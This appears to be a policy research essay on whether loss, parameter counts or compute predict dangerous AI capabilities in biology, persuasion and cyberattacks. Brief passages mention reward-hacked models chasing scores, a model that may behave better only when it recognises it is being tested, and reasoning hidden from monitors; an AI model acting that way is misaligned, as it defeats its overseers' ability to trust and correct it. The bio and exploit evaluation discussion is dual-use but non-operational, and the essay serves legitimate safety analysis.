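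The measurements have weaknesses too. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but argues that most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, must have come from post-training, because loss changed little over that earlier, flatter part of the curve.

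Comparing losses across companies is harder still, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 10. If one company splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 13, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77, and the second model looks much better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this if both companies used the same test text, but each currently uses its own.

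### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered by publishing Anthropic's loss curve with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. The scores below are some of those 机器之心 reports. Each company's losses are on its own scale, so losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
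| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart, and the three older Claude models have equal losses but scores that differ by more than 10 points. The most awkward case for Pachocki is GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".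 A regulator screening models needs an upper bound, because it has to know that the models it exempts are weak, and a high loss doesn't establish that.

Anthropic calculated this index itself and tested its own models in their best configuration, but the ranking of the OpenAI models doesn't depend on that. Ho and colleagues had already ranked them in the same order using public scores, with GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51. Their formula converts capability to task length as exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58), so the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 corresponds to tasks almost five times as long. The gap between GPT-4o and o3, which have practically the same loss, corresponds to tasks about 15 times as long.

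The newer models fit Pachocki's proposal better. The Chinese report gives both loss and index scores for seven Claude models from Fable 5 onwards, including three unreleased ones. The index rises each time loss falls, except that an internal model from August scores slightly below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. Kaplan's best counterexamples come from the period when companies were introducing reinforcement learning for reasoning. Once all of a company's models receive a similar amount of it, loss seems to rank them well again. Loss, like training compute, therefore seems to predict capability only when the training method stays the same.

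Even so, the capability gained from a given drop in loss doesn't look stable. Since early 2026, the pace of improvement has increased much less for OpenAI's index scores than for its loss. METR suggested in a short research note that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis, and that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

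Kaplan also worries that developers could game loss. A developer that wanted to stay under a limit could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text. Each of these can make loss look worse with little effect on the product customers pay for. To make a model look weak on a broad capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, which auditors could more easily detect. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, although he agrees that a company set on sabotaging its own score could do it.

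Kaplan's last objection is that a limit applied only to pre-training would probably lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller and cheaper models. They could also move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage. He considers this the more dangerous route, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic runs thousands of training environments in which such a mistake could occur. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models that went through post-training together, misaligned behavior decreased as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being observed.

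However, as loss falls, models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend any waiting period finding better ways to train. The limit would then delay one generation of models while the methods for training the next kept improving.

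### Persuasion as a separate test

Nearly all the evidence so far consists of benchmark scores, but researchers can measure the effect of political persuasion on people directly. Persuasion also differs from both biology and hacking, so researchers can use it to check whether training methods are important only in mathematics and code.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. They measured how far each conversation shifted people's agreement with a political statement, compared with a control group. Ten times as much pre-training compute was associated with a shift about 1.6 percentage points larger.

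Post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released several months apart, differed by about 3.5 points, although OpenAI had presumably built both on the same pretrained model. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, achieving that gain through scale alone would take more than a hundred times as much compute. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which replies would persuade, and used it to choose among a model's candidate answers. This made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about as persuasive as the earlier version of GPT-4o. Across the study, post-training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting the model to use plenty of facts and evidence increased it by as much as 27%. Where these techniques made models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate.

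Scale had a clearer effect among models that the researchers post-trained in the same way than among commercial models, whose developers each used their own methods. This is consistent with compute predicting capability well except where differences in method obscure its effect. The study can't show whether parameters or training compute caused the effect, because models with more parameters generally also used more training compute.

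This is the evidence for the third view that comes closest to measuring a harmful ability. But changing someone's mind in a single conversation is a modest harm, and it may need much less knowledge and planning than an attack. An 8-billion-parameter model that can argue about taxes as well as GPT-4o won't necessarily match it at finding a flaw in a computer system.

### What still depends on scale

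Compute can still matter under the third view. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company may run thousands of experiments to find a method that lets the final training run use little compute. That run then accounts for only a small part of the compute used to develop the capability, and another developer who learns the method can avoid using much of the rest.

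Better methods may also need large training runs to deliver most of their benefit. Davidson illustrates this with a mixture-of-experts design that saves only 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient.

The numbers above are invented, but measurements support the same conclusion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the innovations they examined accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Small models have therefore progressed much more slowly than the headline figures suggest, and someone with a modest budget can't assume that the frontier's sixfold yearly gain applies to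 them.

Distillation and reinforcement learning also depend on scale, though less directly. Distillation requires a strong teacher model, and Epoch AI notes that reasoning training works well only on a strong pretrained model. The article predicts that new capabilities will keep appearing first among the developers that spend the most on compute. Smaller models can then acquire many of the same skills at a fraction of the cost, and the source of those skills can't be identified from the smaller models' parameter counts or their own training compute.

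## Is help with biological weapons limited by stored knowledge?

The three views lead to different predictions about biology. If expertise in biology consists mostly of facts a model has to memorize, total parameters should best predict how much a model can help. If help depends on general ability, training compute should be the better predictor. If developers can add or remove the relevant knowledge by choosing the training text, neither number will be reliable.

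Making a biological weapon takes several kinds of ability, and a model could help with some and not others:

- Published facts include the properties of pathogens and the steps of standard laboratory methods. A model has to store these or look them up.
- Planning means choosing and ordering the steps within limits of time, money and equipment.
- Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. It draws on both memory and reasoning.
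- Tacit know-how is the skill people gain by handling cells and equipment, which written instructions convey badly.

A model's storage capacity directly affects only how many facts it can store. Most tests measure several abilities at once, so interpreting a score requires knowing which ones it reflects.

### Tests of knowledge and troubleshooting

WMDP, the multiple-choice test whose scores rise with general capability, mainly covers facts. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. The experts who wrote them avoided sensitive information and instead asked about its precursors, neighbors and components. A high score therefore shows knowledge of the surrounding science. The current version has 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them about biology, according to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026).

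A model can improve its score on WMDP's biology questions by getting better at taking tests, without learning any biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, while random guessing gets 25%. They also removed every question that three language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, or about two-thirds.

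The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer to measuring practical help. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, since even four statements allow 16 possible selections. Expert virologists average 22.1%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

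Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a VCT score of 58%, compared with 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 outscored Mythos 5 by 59% to 56%, and Anthropic doesn't consider such differences meaningful. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had already scored 57%, according to *Section 2*, a summary of that model's system card. VCT clearly distinguishes these models from human experts but hardly from one another. It also can't show whether the larger models know more virology, because Anthropic doesn't disclose their sizes.

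### A comparison of open models

Open-weight models are more useful here because their developers usually publish their sizes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on several biology tests, without search tools. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion total parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its pre-training compute, which excludes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips. Kimi K3 has 5.6 times as many total parameters as Beam and 4.4 times as many active ones.

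| Test | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (methods and troubleshooting) | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| VCT, questions without images (methods and troubleshooting) | 52.0% | 50.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting) | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology (advanced research problems) | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| WMDP, chemistry questions (multiple-choice knowledge) | 62.4% | 77.0% |

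The larger model is at least ten points ahead on three of the tests but has no lead on the two that deal with viruses and dangerous pathogens. Those two are the most relevant to weapons, so this result counts against any simple rule that larger models are more dangerous. But they have only 107 and 100 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about five points, and a modest real difference could easily go unnoticed.

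Refusals probably don't explain why Kimi K3 has no lead. Reflection AI marks a refusal on these two tests as a wrong answer, but any refusals probably lowered Beam's scores more than Kimi K3's. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biological requests and Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%.

Kimi K3's largest lead is on the chemistry questions, which rely most on recall. The second view predicts this, but Kimi K3 also has more active parameters, and Moonshot AI trained it on different data. Reflection AI built Beam mainly for coding, reasoning and work as an agent, so it may have focused less on chemistry. Neither this comparison nor Anthropic's results can separate the effects of total parameters, active parameters and training compute. To separate them, researchers would need biology scores from a single family of models in which these quantities vary independently.

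### Novices with an AI model

Trials with human participants test whether people can use what a model knows. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only ordinary internet access. Novices with AI models scored 27.7% on VCT, compared with 5.1% for those without, and 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 10.4%. The models thus raised novices above the experts' average on VCT, though VCT is only a written test.

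The laboratory results were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organization Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resembled producing a virus, and they worked with a harmless one. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or human help.

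Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI doubled or halved the chance of success. AI users more often succeeded at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical model that combined all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

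Everyone in the trial could look up published facts, and 144 of the 153 participants still failed. This suggests that missing facts were not the main obstacle. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the steps by hand. If tacit skill was the main limit, a model with ten times as many parameters might have helped the participants very little.

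The models did cause some of the failures, however. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The models' errors could reflect missing knowledge or poor reasoning about sequences. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are old by current standards, and newer models may make fewer of these errors.

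In a smaller trial, Reflection AI compared Beam and Kimi K3 directly. It gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known dangerous virus, with no laboratory work. The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, so the trial provides very little evidence about the effect of model size.

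### What experts still find missing

Experts already have much of the tacit skill that novices lack, so their experience with models is better evidence of the models' own limits. In an exercise that Anthropic describes, five teams using Mythos 5.1 had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Each team paired a biologist with an experienced user of AI models, and only two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The model seems to have supplied much of the specialist knowledge that the three teams without a specialist lacked.

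The remaining weaknesses are mostly in judgment. Biologists who probed Mythos 5.1 for dangerous uses gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. They found that it recombined published work well but rarely proposed anything new. Its first plans were too optimistic, and it revised them only when a user objected. Some of its calculations were off by a factor of ten or more, and some of the quantities it stated were guesses. It also sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, which could be a failure of memory, but the other faults don't seem to come from a lack of stored facts.

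Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its safety framework. It treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with a basic technical background make known weapons, though it isn't certain. It judges that the model can't yet replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much the same assessment of the model that followed in November. Mythos 5.2 is strong at reviewing literature and analyzing data but poor at judging what is new or important. Graders estimated that the work participants did with it would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

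Help with planning can also improve while knowledge scores barely change. Mythos Preview matched or slightly exceeded earlier models on VCT, according to *Section 2*. But in a virology planning trial, its users made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for users of the older Claude Opus 4.6. Better reasoning, better training, or knowledge that VCT doesn't cover could explain this.

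### Removing the facts

The most direct way to test whether stored knowledge limits help with biological weapons is to remove that knowledge and change nothing else. O'Brien and colleagues trained several dense models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, which takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model. They left the training text unfiltered for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for the others. Their stronger filter discarded any document that contained at least two key terms from a list compiled from more than 24,000 relevant documents. This removed about 8% of the training documents. A weaker filter used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep some harmless documents that the stronger filter would have discarded.

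The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on WMDP's biology questions. When the test hid the list of options so that models couldn't compare them, the filtered models scored no better than chance. All the models had the same total parameters, active parameters and training compute, so no threshold based on those quantities could have distinguished them. This is strong evidence for the third view, at least for factual knowledge. However, the models were small, and even the unfiltered one correctly answered only about half of the standard WMDP questions. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from what remained.

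Filtering also stops working once someone supplies the documents. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, made them worse at using the abstracts. But no defense worked against an attacker who both trained the model further on the subject and gave it the documents.

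The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so they mainly tested reading. Using a paper to troubleshoot a failed experiment is harder, and a model that has never learned the subject may be much worse at it.

### Would a specialist field fit in a small model?

If a developer can take a subject out of a model, someone else can train a model mostly on that subject. A rough calculation shows how large it would have to be. The figures are illustrative and don't describe any real collection of papers:

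- A field has 10,000 papers of 50,000 characters each, or 5 × 10⁸ characters.
- At about 1 bit of information per character, the papers hold 5 × 10⁸ bits.
- At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs 250 million parameters to store them.

That is about a four-thousandth of Kimi K2's parameter count. The estimate may be too high, because papers repeat one another and nobody needs every sentence. It may also be too low, because the 2-bit figure assumes about 1,000 exposures to each fact and leaves no room for language skills. With 100 exposures, the model would need 500 million parameters.

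Training on the papers would also take little compute. At four characters per token, they contain 125 million tokens. A thousand passes through them would take 6 × (2.5 × 10⁸) × (1.25 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the EU's lowest threshold. A model's total size therefore limits how many subjects it can know in detail, but does little to limit how much it can know about any one of them.

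But a model needs more than room to store the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training their filtered models on a specialist collection of roughly 150 million tokens, about as large as the one in the illustration. At 2 bits per parameter, the models had more than 20 times the capacity they needed. Yet after two passes through the collection, they still showed substantial resistance to learning the subject. This may be partly because two exposures are far too few, as the capacity experiments suggest. A much more persistent attacker might succeed in restoring the knowledge, but a model that can recite a field's papers may still be unable to use them to solve problems.

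### Search as a substitute for memory

A model with few parameters can use a search engine to find papers containing facts it never learned. If search works well enough, the model's usefulness would depend more on how well it reasons, and total parameter count would be a poor guide to danger even for tasks that require many obscure facts.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little uplift when people can easily find the material without it. The novice study suggests that finding material is only part of the difficulty. Its control group could search the web and still got only about 5% of the VCT questions right. AI users did more than five times as well, perhaps because a model can work out which facts apply to a problem. For one task, the participants received the main paper on the method. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* suggests that they then had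 to interpret the literature rather than search for it.

These models also had extensive stored knowledge, so the study can't show whether a small model with a good search tool would have helped as much. Someone new to a field may not know what to search for, and a model with little stored knowledge may have the same problem. Search also can't retrieve skills that nobody has written down, though videos may convey some of them.

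Test conditions therefore affect which measure looks best. Reflection AI gave the models no tools for VCT, so they had to rely on memory and reasoning. The experts who examined Mythos 5.1 generally had web search and research tools, which would hide many gaps in its memory. A regulator who looked only at scores from tests without tools could underestimate a small model that reasons well.

### Models of biological sequences

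Some models learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. President Biden's now-revoked executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on such data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The lower threshold makes sense if a specialized model can be dangerous at a much smaller scale than a general one.

General language models have started to compete with these specialized models. Anthropic and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics gave Claude models 1,000 unpublished variants of the outer shell of a harmless virus and asked which would assemble correctly. Using only its own knowledge and reasoning, Mythos 5.1 did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. A threshold that covered only sequence models would therefore miss some of the relevant ability. The test covered one task and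 one size of one protein model, so it doesn't show whether protein models keep improving as they get larger.

In another version of the test, the Claude models had to train their own protein model on one H100 chip for up to 24 hours. Even at full speed, the chip would perform less than 10²⁰ FLOP in that time, under a thousandth of the old threshold. A small model's training compute is no indication of the ability of the larger model that built it.

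In a separate test, Dyno supplied RNA sequences with numerical scores but didn't disclose what the scores measured, so remembering published biology can't have helped much. The models had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. On prediction, Mythos 5.1 did better than the 90th percentile of 57 people from the field, which points to skill in data analysis more than stored knowledge. Anthropic considers both tests only early indicators, since designing a sequence is a small part of developing a weapon.

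### An experiment that could separate the views

Researchers could settle much of this by training one family of mixture-of-experts models from scratch, with the same text and the same post-training. They would vary one quantity at a time:

- To change total parameters, they would add experts and keep active parameters and training tokens fixed.
- To change active parameters, they would send each token to more experts and keep total parameters and training tokens fixed.
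- To change training compute without changing the model's size, they would train for longer on new text.
- To change stored knowledge, they would repeat some of the runs with the relevant biology removed.

Every model would answer the same questions with and without the relevant papers, and experts would sort the questions beforehand into recall and troubleshooting. VCT-style tests are too short for this, because reducing the sampling error from five percentage points to two would take about 600 questions. The experiment would also be expensive, because the models would have to be large enough to solve some of the troubleshooting problems.

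If the second view is right, recall should rise with total parameters, but the advantage of larger models should mostly disappear once all the models have access to the papers. Troubleshooting should depend more on active parameters. If training compute is the best predictor, models trained with equal compute should get similar scores whatever their total size. If data matters most, removing biology from the training data should change the scores more than any realistic change in size or compute.

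A laboratory trial with harmless tasks would then have to test whether the differences in scores affect how well people do with the models' help. It could compare only two or three models. If 6.6% of people succeed with one model, reliably detecting that another doubles the rate would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as in the Active Site trial. Measuring how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues also did, should require fewer people.

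## Is cyberattack capability limited by knowledge or by reasoning?

WMDP tests knowledge useful for hacking in the same way as knowledge of biology and chemistry, although hacking poses a different problem. A cyberattack happens on computers, where a language model with the right tools can act directly, whereas making a biological weapon takes physical work that the model can't do. The model can often read the program it is attacking and find out within seconds whether an attempt worked, so much of the information it needs is outside its weights.

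The second view makes a different prediction for each part of an attack:

| Ability | What it requires | Measure it should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling publicly known flaws | Stored facts | Total parameters |
| Finding a new flaw in code | Reasoning about the code, plus some background knowledge of software | Active parameters and inference compute |
| Carrying out a long operation | Many dependent decisions, with chances to retry | Inference compute, with active parameters affecting the reliability of each step |

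If training compute is the best predictor, all three abilities should rise with it. If methods and data matter most, models of the same size should differ widely.

### Known flaws

Public databases list known software flaws, so a model with web access has little need to memorize them. Specialist training can also make up for small size. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of security models from IBM Research with 4 billion to 20 billion parameters. On matching reports of flaws to the right type of weakness, the 20-billion-parameter model ranked first and the 4-billion-parameter one second, ahead of the frontier models. There are far fewer types of weakness than individual flaws, so this task is an easy test of how much knowledge a model can store. AISLE has an interest in the result, since its product uses models from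 several developers to find and repair flaws.

### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access because the model had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, responded by giving some of the same flawed code to smaller models, most of them open-weight (*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*). All eight models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, recognized a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD.

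Two harder tests separated the models. One was a subtle 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. The other was the FreeBSD code after its developers had repaired it, which Fort added when a critic noticed that a small model still reported the flaw. The table shows the models whose sizes are public:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Repaired code judged safe |
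|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 5.1 billion | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | B+ | not reported |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | B− | 0 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | C | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | F | 2 of 3 |

Neither parameter count ranks the models in the order of their grades. Total parameters come slightly closer, since the three largest models earned an A+, an A− and a B−. However, each grade is based on a single answer, which AISLE graded itself.

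The two gpt-oss models are the most useful pair to compare, because both come from OpenAI. The larger has six times as many total parameters but only 1.4 times as many active ones, and it did much better on both tests. That result favors total parameters on a task that the second view classes as reasoning. But OpenAI may also have trained the larger model with more compute. The smaller model also did better on a simpler exercise, in which code looked unsafe but wasn't. The larger model failed that exercise, as did most of the frontier models Fort tried.

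Critics' more basic objection was that Fort had isolated the relevant code and explained its context, whereas Mythos had to find the flaws in entire codebases. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the models Fort tested also received hints about what to look for. The amount of help can greatly change results. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, one model's score on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws, differed fivefold between the settings with the least and most context.

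Fort acknowledges that the experiments didn't test a full search. He argues that a good harness, the software that gives a model tools and divides up its work, can isolate the code to examine, and that many cheap models searching everywhere would find more than one expensive model that has to choose where to look. This works only if false alarms are rare. On the repaired code, the six models he tested raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 attempts. At that rate, a model searching a program with 100,000 functions, ten of them seriously flawed, would raise about 67,000 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is probably much lower, because repaired code still looks like the flawed original, but even a 1% rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms for ten real flaws.

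Fort replied in the comments on the essay that AISLE's complete system had found previously unknown flaws in heavily reviewed software such as curl, FreeBSD and OpenSSL. That is much stronger evidence about the system than the experiments with isolated code. However, the system uses a range of models, so its record doesn't show what small models could find.

Independent work supports part of AISLE's case. The security researcher Niels Provos reports in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* that a purpose-built harness reproduced Mythos's findings and found new flaws using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. The harness searched autonomously, which answers the objection about isolated code. The result shows that finding such flaws doesn't require Mythos, but because these are all strong general models, it doesn't show that a very small model is enough. For *Beyond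 Fable*, the security consultancy SRLabs ran several models on two codebases and found that each caught different kinds of flaw. Claude was best at reasoning about how a system fits together, while the much smaller Gemma 4 was good at spotting patterns line by line within a limited set of files.

### Turning a flaw into an attack

An attacker who finds a flaw also needs an exploit, a working way to use it. Models differ more at this stage. Forescout, another security firm, found that all the models it tested could do basic vulnerability research, but only half could produce working exploits on their own. A year earlier, 55% of the models tested had failed at the research and 93% at the exploits.

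Anthropic also considers exploit development Mythos Preview's main advance. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into usable components and combine those into complete attacks. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks for *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* and agrees that exploit development improved a great deal. Fort's experiment is consistent with this. When he described the main practical obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, none of the smaller models found Mythos's solution. Several proposed plausible alternatives, but nobody tested them.

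### Long operations on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built simulated company networks that a model must take over. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, including both what it reads and what it writes.

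In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later succeeded in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3, which succeeded in one of ten. By then, the strongest American models had succeeded in six or seven.

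| Model | Total parameters | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 750 billion | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | undisclosed | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 17 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | undisclosed | 22 |
| Leading American models, July 2026 | undisclosed | 28.5 |

Small differences in reliability could produce gaps of this size. Suppose every step succeeds with the same probability *p* and the first failure ends the attempt. The average number of completed steps is then *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³². A success rate of about 92% per step gives 11 steps, 96% gives 17, and 99.3% gives 28.5. These percentages aren't estimates of actual reliability, because real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which looks more like one hard step than a constant chance of failure at every step.

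Kimi K3 has 3.7 times as many total parameters as GLM-5.2 and got further on the same token budget. It also scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24% on ExploitBench, which tests exploit development on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. These results are consistent with total parameters playing a role, but the two models come from different companies and differ in design, data and post-training. Despite its size, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program on ExploitBench, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

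GLM-5.2's results show that skill on short tasks doesn't guarantee success on long ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the model matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on narrow tasks, but only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. The testing firm Irregular found a similar gap in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). On bounded tasks, the model showed technical depth comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it completed none of the multi-stage scenarios, often finishing the early stages and then failing to build on them. Irregular attributes this to weak sustained execution rather than a lack of technique, so more stored facts about hacking would probably have helped little.

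These networks are easier targets than well-defended real ones because they have no human defenders or defensive tools, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. Tests on them come closer to measuring a dangerous capability than multiple-choice questions do, but they show only what a model can do against a small, weakly protected network that someone has already entered.

### Success rises with the token budget

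The second view predicts that a model allowed to work for longer should get further. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* tested this and found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10.

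*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested ten models on 71 self-contained hacking puzzles, with five attempts at each. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. The contrast suggests that hacking depends less on what a model already knows, but a larger budget also raised scores by about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge taken without tools. Feedback may matter more than whether a task requires knowledge or reasoning. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, and in the hacking puzzles the models found out immediately when they had succeeded.

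Feedback might also explain a result in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compared attack and defense. Success on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, rose with spending. On BOTS v1, which tests the ability to investigate attacks, spending more didn't reliably help, and the best score came from a relatively cheap set of runs.

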